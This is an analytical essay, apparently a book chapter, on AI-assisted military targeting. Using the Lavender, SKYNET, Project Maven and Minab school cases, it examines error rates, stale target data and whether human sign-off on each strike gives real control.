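The check did catch some errors. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a female voice meant the target was misidentified. The officer would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would approve the strike if the militant had given it to his brother. Suppose 10 of every 100 flagged people were flagged by mistake, and three of those 10 are women. The check removes the three women and leaves seven mistakes among 97 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to about 7.

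Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and another officer thought investigating each junior militant during a war was a waste of time. B.'s argument is worth taking seriously because angry and exhausted people also make mistakes. Testing it would require the error rate of analysts who had read the same files, and neither officer gave one. But the alternatives to Lavender include the army's earlier practice of not bombing junior fighters at home, as well as a hurried human search for 37,000 of them.

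#### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually.

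The denial that any system predicts membership is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of the lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, speaking as "Colonel Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army ranked the results, set a threshold, and first used the system in May 2021. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

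The rest of the statement could be literally true, because a ranking of residents is not a list of confirmed operatives until someone orders officers to treat it as one. The officers say they were given that order. The directives also show only what analysts were supposed to do. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

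The testimony has weaknesses too. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved the lists. In a later podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that checking that the target was male remained the only identity check for many months. These accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same practice. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* reports that its writer's own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, so the evidence for the system's existence and importance does not depend on one reporter. But as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

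### SKYNET

The American slides on SKYNET describe a test, which the accounts of Lavender do not. SKYNET was a National Security Agency (NSA) program to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 leaked slides from June 2012. The analysts had records for about 55 million phones in Pakistan and about 80 features, many related to travel. They had seven known couriers.

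They tested the program by hiding one courier at a time, training it on the other six and a random set of other Pakistanis, and checking how highly it scored the hidden courier. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The best method was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data. With the cutoff set to catch half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones.

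To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent, or eight phones in 100,000.

The two rates come to about 99,000 and 4,400 wrong flags among 55 million phones. The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the better version would find 500 of them among 4,900 flagged phones, and about 90 percent of its flags would be wrong. More than 99 percent of the earlier version's flags would be wrong.

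Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought even these rates were too good to be true. He called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it had trained the program, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. His main complaint, quoted in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, was that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train and test the program on.

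The analysts hid each courier in turn, a standard precaution against testing a program on the examples it learned from, but seven people is still a small sample. Half of seven is three or four, and finding four out of seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The seven also all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and may have travelled in similar ways, so the test shows little about couriers who behaved differently. Ball did not object to the random forest itself, calling it a good algorithm in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*.

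According to the slides, the NSA was also already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the country, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The program had evidently picked up something that also interested the NSA's analysts, but this does not show that the 21 phones belonged to couriers or anything about the other 479.

Ahmad Zaidan is probably the best-known person to have been wrongly flagged. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that the analysts thought was his, and they noted on their slide that he worked for Al Jazeera. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) explains that he was the network's Islamabad bureau chief and often went to conflict areas to report. The program may have measured his movements accurately, but they resembled a courier's because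 reporters also travel to meet militants.

Nobody outside the government knows whether a SKYNET score ever contributed to a drone strike. The results in the slides are labeled preliminary and concern whom the NSA was monitoring, not whom to kill, so claims that the program killed thousands of people go well beyond the evidence. But the United States was carrying out signature strikes in Pakistan in 2012, so it is plausible that a score contributed to one. If the NSA used the list only to choose phones for closer study, the 4,400 wrong flags invaded people's privacy and created a lot of work, but using the list to choose whom to attack would have been indefensible.

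### Object detection in Maven

The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrower task, finding people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Developers train its software on images in which people have marked these objects, and the software then highlights similar shapes in new images. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines these detections with other intelligence on one screen. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), though many of them presumably have no role in choosing targets.

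OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a North Carolina army base. A program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers looked at the picture and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The published accuracy figures for Project Maven's software are hard to compare. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project is less favourable. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later spotted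 a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

The software's newest overall accuracy figure is about 60 percent, which Air Force Times attributed in 2026 to Defense Department data. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the software correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Snow, dense foliage and decoys make the software less reliable. *‘We want to use it for everything’*, another 2026 article, reports that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq.

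An officer cannot learn from any of these percentages how likely a particular detection is to be right. If 60 percent means that the software correctly identifies 60 of every 100 tanks, the officer still doesn't know how many tractors it also labels as tanks. Manson's book includes a more useful figure. Long after the United States had begun using Maven to help Ukraine, the software still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book.

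At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 wrong detections. If the area held 60 enemy vehicles and the software found 36 of them, only about one detection in 29 would be right. This is only an illustration, because the figures may come from different sensors and versions. The base-rate problem is the same as before, with empty land in place of innocent people. An analyst may be able to dismiss most of the 1,000 at a glance because they are barns or rocks, but the ones that look like military trucks would take longer.

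#### A correct detection of the wrong people

Even a correct detection may not establish that anyone belongs to the approved category. On October 27, 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a survivor, Barakat, who said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

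The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was thinking its passengers were a threat, and a program that found vehicles with 100 percent accuracy would have led to the same attack. The military presumably used Maven to detect things that people would overlook, but the three men might have been safer if nobody had noticed them.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian deaths rose after its introduction, but the military has not disclosed which strikes the software assisted, so the increase cannot be attributed to Maven. A member of the Maven team made the equally untested argument that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians whom an American strike killed during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021.

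Maven now does more than sort images. US forces reportedly used it with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in the war against Iran that began in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The organization warns that people who use such systems may be unable to tell when an inference is unreliable. The figures for recognizing tanks don't measure how well a system chooses which targets matter most.

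Similar software can look for civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the military's no-strike list, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs. Users also choose how far from the target to search and how many times to run the check. If they set the distance at 200 metres, a school 250 metres away will not appear. A clinic next door to the target that opened last month will appear only if one of the chosen sources includes it.

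## What approving each strike adds once its category is approved

An officer who signs off on a flagged target always has the right to refuse it. But if everything the officer knows about the target comes from the software that flagged it, the officer cannot tell a wrong flag from a right one and will probably approve both.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Top executives can reject any project a division proposes, for example, but they often approve whatever it sends them.

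In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first, some of them bad. Both can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she chooses the project she likes best and can ignore the subordinate's advice. If only the subordinate finds out, her best choice is to approve his proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be much worse. He then has real authority, even though she could have rejected it.

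The superior's expected gain is:

expected gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of finding out

Here B is what the best project is worth to her, E is the chance she identifies it, and e is the chance the subordinate finds a project to propose. The last term, α, is the share of B she gets on average from the project he likes best.

Finding out for herself is therefore worth (1 − eα) × B. Suppose the subordinate always has a proposal, so e is 1. If his proposals give her 60 percent of B on average, finding out is worth 40 percent of B. If they give her 95 percent, it is worth only 5 percent, an eighth as much. Similarly, an officer who has heard that the software is 95 percent accurate has much less reason to check its results than one who has heard that it is 60 percent accurate. Checking less makes sense only if the figure is correct, and the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition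 program shows that it may not be.

When the truck strike is approved by category, everything the colonel sees comes from the software, so the colonel's E is close to zero. The people who defined the category, wrote the target profile and set the cutoff hold the real authority over the strike, though perhaps none of them knows this truck exists.

In one respect the colonel is worse off than the superior in the model. The superior's subordinate knows what his proposal is worth, but the software's wrong flags can look exactly like its right ones. An officer who defers to the software may do so when nobody knows what the target is.

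An army that uses software to propose targets also gains less from lax checking than a company does. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates search harder for good projects when they don't expect their superior to overrule them, and that a company should therefore keep its managers somewhat overloaded. Frequent refusals might discourage a human analyst, but they don't affect how thoroughly software searches.

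The model assumes that the superior would rather approve an unexamined proposal than do nothing. That is doubtful for a list of people to kill. In the earlier example, the strict cutoff produced a list of 22,900 people, of whom 18,000 were members of the armed group and 4,900 were not, or about 3.7 members for each non-member. If a commander thinks killing one non-member does more harm than killing 3.7 members does good, approving the whole list is worse than approving none of it.

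An uninformed officer has a better option than either, which is to refuse to sign until somebody shows that the flagged phone still belongs to the militant. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would do real damage, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposed project is not one of them. This works only with evidence the superior can verify, which economists call hard information. A recording of yesterday's call might qualify, but a score of 87 out of 100 does not.

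### Four conditions for sign-off to add control

For case-by-case sign-off to improve the choice of strikes, four things have to be true:

1. The officer has information that the sorting system did not use.
2. The officer may refuse for reasons other than that the target falls outside the approved category.
3. The officer has time to get the information and think about it.
4. Nobody penalizes the officer for refusing.

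An officer could check a strike against information the system did not process, such as live video, a report from someone on the ground or an intercepted call. Spending longer on the same phone records the system used helps less, because anything misleading in them is likely to mislead the officer too. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 could have held fire, but they lacked a reliable source of information.

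The grounds for refusal matter because a person can fit the approved category and still be a bad target. Suppose 4,000 of the 18,000 group members on the list are cooks and clerks who never fight. An officer who may check only whether the target is a member has to approve all 4,000, even when there is strong evidence that they don't fight. An officer with wider grounds can refuse those strikes, and can also refuse a strike because a family has just arrived or because the target is not important enough to justify the two civilian deaths the bomb would probably cause.

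Extra work can penalize an officer for refusing a strike, even without a reprimand. Suppose approving a strike takes one click, while refusing it takes a 20-minute report and a call to a general. An officer with 90 seconds for each target would fall about 13 targets behind with every refusal.

Wrongly refusing a strike is also more likely to come to light than wrongly approving one. If an officer refuses a strike on a launcher and it fires that night, everyone in the headquarters will hear about it, but after an approved strike on a plumber's truck, the headquarters may record a destroyed launcher and never learn of the mistake. This gives an officer who cares about promotion a reason to approve strikes when in doubt, even if nobody ever mentions it.

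Officers who are free to refuse strikes may rarely do so. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates often don't make proposals they expect to be rejected, so a count of refusals can understate how much control the superior has. Human analysts probably hold back targets in this way. Software will do the same only if somebody uses the refusals to correct its cutoff or its training examples.

### What different checks do to the list

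The list of 22,900 people is 78.6 percent accurate before anyone reviews it. Suppose officers check only that each target is male, as they reportedly did in about 20 seconds for people whom Lavender had flagged. If all the members are men and 5 percent of the people wrongly flagged are women, the check removes 245 people and raises accuracy to 79.5 percent.

Now suppose that officers check each flag against a source that the sorting system did not use. This independent check catches 60 percent of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the members, which raises accuracy to 89.7 percent. The table also includes officers who reread the records that the system used. They catch 10 percent of the wrong flags and reject 5 percent of the members.

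| Check | Wrong flags removed | Members removed | People left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 22,900 | 78.6% |
| Sex only | 245 | 0 | 22,655 | 79.5% |
| Same records again | 490 | 900 | 21,510 | 79.5% |
| Independent source | 2,940 | 900 | 19,060 | 89.7% |

Rereading the records does no more for accuracy than listening for a male voice, and the army loses 900 correct targets by it.

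The catch rates are invented, but the same calculation works for any rates. If officers refuse a share *c* of the wrong flags and a share *r* of the correct ones, the number of correct targets per wrong one changes by a factor of (1 − r) ÷ (1 − c). With the independent check, that factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, so the list goes from 3.7 members per wrong flag to 8.7. If *c* equals *r*, the officers' refusals are no better than random, and if *r* is larger, they make the list less accurate. For example, officers who refused 10 percent of the members and 5 percent of the wrong flags would lower its accuracy to 77.7 percent.

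Even the independent check leaves 1,960 people wrongly flagged, and it tests only for membership. If 4,000 of the original 18,000 members were cooks and clerks, about 3,800 of them would still be on the list, and only about 70 percent of the people on it would be fighters.

The better check would take half an hour per person, or 11,450 hours for the whole list. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day would need about four weeks to complete it, but they could finish the 20-second check in under three hours. A commander who wants the list by tomorrow will be tempted to count the 20-second check as a review.

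Requiring a second signature may help less than expected. Aghion and Tirole find that when several superiors share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to check, although the extra people can still make up for this if checking quickly exhausts each of them. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60 percent of the wrong flags. Two reviewers who kept up that rate and used different sources might catch 84 percent between them. But if each checks less carefully because of the other and catches only 35 percent, together they catch about 58 percent, slightly less than one reviewer alone.

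### The pace of strikes on Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States began bombing Iran in a campaign it called Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 13,000 by April 6, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 350 a day. The total excludes later strikes, such as those in July, when American forces were again bombing Iran every night (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*).

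According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the first day's pace was reportedly ten times what staffs could process before they had the Maven Smart System. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

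One person approving 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work around the clock would have about 14 minutes per target, or about 41 minutes at the campaign's average pace.

These figures are less alarming because much of the scrutiny took place before the day of the strike. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the campaign followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets, as quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Analysts may have spent days studying a missile site long before an officer gave it a final check. The pace also fell after the first day, and the total after 48 hours was a little over 1,250, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. This drop suggests that the first day's strikes used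 up a large part of a list drawn up before the war.

Preparing targets before the war leaves approvers much more time for each new one. Ten approvers on duty for 24 hours have 240 hours between them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets were on the prewar list and took only two minutes each to confirm. Confirming them would take about 27 hours and leave more than an hour for each of the 200 new targets. If only 200 targets were on the prewar list, each of the 800 new ones would get about 17 minutes.

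The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people approved targets or what share of the targets it had prepared in advance. A remark by General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, suggests that the share may not always be high. He said the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours" (quoted by Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). If he meant dynamic targeting in the doctrinal sense, nobody had scheduled these targets in advance, but he may have been using the word loosely.

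Earlier work on a target helps the approver only if it is still accurate and the approver knows its findings. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who see the annual report only when it is finished and usually have to accept it. An officer who first hears of a target when the request for approval arrives is in a similar position, even if other people have studied the target for a year.

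"Seconds" probably does not describe the approval itself. Stanley also writes that synchronizing targeting in the Middle East now takes hours, down from weeks. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, spoke of AI tools that sift data in seconds. Some of the time was saved on clerical work. In a video that Lyngaas describes, Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

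CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If most of the other 1,980 were copying coordinates between screens, the Army lost little judgment when it stopped needing them, though some presumably noticed mistakes as they copied. Whether the remaining 20 notice as many depends on whether they use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to approve more targets. The figures from Iran suggest that a good part of it went into approving more targets.

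Urgency makes careful checking less likely even when officers are conscientious. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives, and the project loses value while she investigates. The sooner the opportunity will expire, the less she investigates, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. A commander has little time to check a strike on a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. There is usually more time to check a strike on a headquarters building, so a commander who gives it the same few minutes is choosing to check less than she could.

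### The Pentagon's answer that humans decide

The Pentagon responds to these worries by saying that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026 that "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Cooper said at an April briefing that humans are "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

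These statements describe formal authority. They may all be true, but they would be equally true of an officer who has a day for each target and of one who has 86 seconds and a label.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, similarly argues in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement and ignores the choices people made earlier in the process. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only supervises if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. In the same way, an officer who presses a button is in the loop for the strike but may have had no part in choosing the target.

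DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies something like a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed way, and should openly adopt one that covers the design of a system as well as its use. That seems right, since the people with real authority often do their work at the design stage. Such a standard would also mean examining the engineer who sets the cutoff as closely as the officer who signs off on the strike.

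Critics outside the military have focused on the human sign-off on each strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers supposedly review every target but may rely too much on the system. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

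Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. According to Just Security, nearly all of them would require some form of human control but don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Some come closer to the four conditions than others. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous results to a person for further review, which would give officers more time for the cases most likely to be wrong but would not help with a wrong flag that has a high score. Mark Kelly's bill would require training and design features that help commanders understand what a system is doing. An officer who understands a system well may know when to distrust it, but still needs another source to find out whether a particular truck carries rockets.

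### The case for deciding by rule

One could also conclude that armies should stop expecting much from the officer who approves each strike and put the effort into the rule for the category. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit make the general argument, though not about targeting, in *Second-Order Decisions* (1998). They describe ways people avoid making the same hard decision repeatedly, one of which is to think hard once and adopt a rule that makes later decisions easy. In their account, sensible people try to limit the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes.

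Suppose an army expects to find 1,000 air-defence radars. Lawyers and analysts could spend 500 hours writing a careful rule, and an officer would then need five minutes to apply it to each radar, for a total of about 580 hours. Deciding each case from scratch might take two hours per radar, or 2,000 hours. The rule saves about 1,400 hours. If it also leads to five more wrong strikes than case-by-case decisions would, the army has to decide whether the time saved justifies them. It could also use some of that time to check the doubtful cases.

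Rules have other advantages in war. As in the truck example, a headquarters can take weeks to write one calmly, while an officer may have only minutes to decide on a strike. A rule treats the first target and the nine-hundredth alike. Lawyers can review one rule much more thoroughly than 1,000 separate decisions, and if they find a mistake they can correct it for every later target.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think that rules work best when there are many similar decisions and frequent turnover among the people making them, as in the army. The institution also needs good reason to believe that its rule is accurate and that people will follow it. Rules do badly when circumstances change quickly, because the people who wrote them could not foresee the new cases. A strict rule also allows no rebuttal, so it will sometimes give a result that anyone looking at the facts could see was wrong.

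By these standards, a rule for air-defence radars is promising because there are many of them, they resemble one another, and few civilians own anything similar. A rule for bombing junior fighters at home is much less promising because the most important factor is who else is in the house, which differs from one house to the next and can change in an evening.

When officers all apply the same rule, they also all repeat its errors. If ten officers use their own judgment, one careless officer may approve wrong strikes while the other nine do not. If all ten apply a rule that misclassifies ambulances as military trucks, they will all approve strikes on ambulances until somebody notices. So the argument for rules is strong only where an army investigates the results of its strikes and changes the rule when those results are bad.

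An army that relies on a category rule while still requiring a signature for each strike can weaken both checks. Headquarters may accept a loose category because an officer will look at each target, while the officer approves the target because headquarters has already done the legal work. Each could have been more careful without the other. If the army admitted that the rule determines which strikes are approved, headquarters would know that nobody else was going to catch its mistakes.

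It is better to let the rule settle ordinary cases and have the officer look for exceptions. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption that evidence can rebut. "Attack flagged trucks, except civilian ones" is a rule with an exception. "Treat flagged trucks as military unless somebody shows that they are civilian" is a presumption. Both lead to the same decision when the officer knows what the truck is. When the officer doesn't know, the presumption lets the strike go ahead, while the rule requires the officer to find out first.

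## Keeping an approval current and within its terms

An approval that was sound when headquarters gave it can later cover strikes that nobody decided on. The facts may change while the order stays the same, so that permission to bomb a barracks becomes permission to bomb whatever now occupies the building. Officers may also stretch the category to include targets that headquarters never intended. An outdated file changes what an approval covers without anyone choosing the change, unlike Israel's decision to raise its civilian harm allowance or American presidents' decisions to rewrite their counterterrorism rules.

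### The school at Minab

In 2013 the building of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, in the southern Iranian town of Minab, stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the rest of the base and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026), which reviewed the satellite pictures, adds that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes.

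The American record did not change. The official target database, MIDB, belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a separate digital tool that had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The target data that the DIA passed to Central Command for the war still labeled the school a military target.

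Outdated imagery only partly explains the strike. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. But a satellite picture from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. If both dates are right, the imagery on file was probably good enough to show a school, and nobody had looked at it again to check what the building was.

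According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. They said senior officers received messages that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", meaning checked again before a strike to confirm that it still held. Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources thought this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

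So these commanders, unlike the colonel in the truck example, had a reason to doubt the target. But if the warnings applied to a large part of the list, they gave nobody a reason to single out the school.

Other checks might have flagged the school. It is unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut their numbers by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. A collateral damage estimate would have left out the pupils, because the database listed the school itself as the target.

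On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the school during the school day.

#### Counting the dead

Airwars (2026) has identified by name 157 people who were killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead.

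Many reports give higher figures, usually 168 dead, and some give 168 children and 14 adults, which they attribute to Iranian state media. The later, lower counts are more reliable. At first, rescuers could not identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and the prosecutor lowered the official total after an investigation that included DNA tests. An Iranian official had no obvious reason to lower the total unless the evidence required it.

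#### The unpublished investigation

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. Analysts first establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it destroyed. In the third stage, DIA analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. In this case, the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

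That general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. The official said the failures went back years and needed further study. On October 15, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. Bloomberg's sources said the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had announced no release date as of October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

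President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

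The secrecy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although CNN's sources pointed out that this material could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid another such mistake.

#### What is known about AI's role

In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had been on file for years. In September, Bloomberg reported that software had played a larger part. People involved in the internal review said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag this entry.

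Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are broadly consistent. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it, years before Maven recommended anything in Iran. Maven then apparently passed the error on, and cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice. No published evidence shows that software mistook a picture of the school for a base or ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

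"Recommended" could mean that Maven helped choose the target by ranking the school above thousands of other sites, or merely that it copied an existing entry onto a list. It is also unclear whether the language model Claude was involved with this target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the approving officer saw on the screen, or for how long.

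### How fast a target list goes stale

Suppose that 3 percent of the correct entries on a target list become wrong each year, because a unit moves out or a building changes hands. If nobody rechecks them, the share that is wrong after *t* years is:

share wrong = 1 − 0.97^t

That is 3 percent after one year, 14 percent after five and 26 percent after ten. Of 1,000 targets that an army entered ten years ago and never rechecked, about 263 would no longer match their descriptions on the list. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 20 years old, according to The Decoder. At 3 percent a year, 46 percent of such entries would be wrong.

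Most of the wrong entries would probably be empty sheds and abandoned offices, and firing a missile at one would mainly waste money. But if one in 20 of the 263 had become a school, clinic or block of flats, the list would contain about 13 such buildings.

An army can keep the errors down by rechecking the entries on its list. The table assumes a list of 10,000 entries, three hours of an analyst's time per recheck, and rechecks spread evenly over the years.

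| Time between rechecks | Share of the list that is wrong, on average | Analyst hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| 2 years | 3.0% | 15,000 |
| 5 years | 7.2% | 6,000 |
| 10 years | 13.8% | 3,000 |

At 1,500 working hours per analyst, a two-year cycle would take ten people. That is a small number for a large air force, and about the size of the civilian harm team that Central Command lost.

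The figures in the table also depend on every recheck finding every error. If analysts find only half of the wrong entries each time, the average error rate on a two-year cycle rises from 3 percent to about 8 percent. The Minab case suggests that rechecks can miss errors, because staff reviewed that building several times.

The 3 percent rate is invented, and no single rate would fit a whole list. A mobile launcher's position may be out of date within the hour, while a runway stays a runway for decades. The entry for a building on the edge of a base, in a growing town, goes out of date at a rate somewhere in between, and an error there is more likely to lead to deaths than one in the desert.

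### Talon Anvil and self-defense

A category can also go wrong while all the intelligence is fresh. Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that picked targets in Syria from 2014 to 2019, during the war against ISIS. The New York Times reporters Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described it in 2021, mostly from interviews with anonymous current and former officials. Soldiers from Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, ran the cell in three shifts a day, at times with fewer than 20 people. Four of the officials said these fairly low-ranking soldiers, not senior commanders, ordered most of the strikes in the air war.

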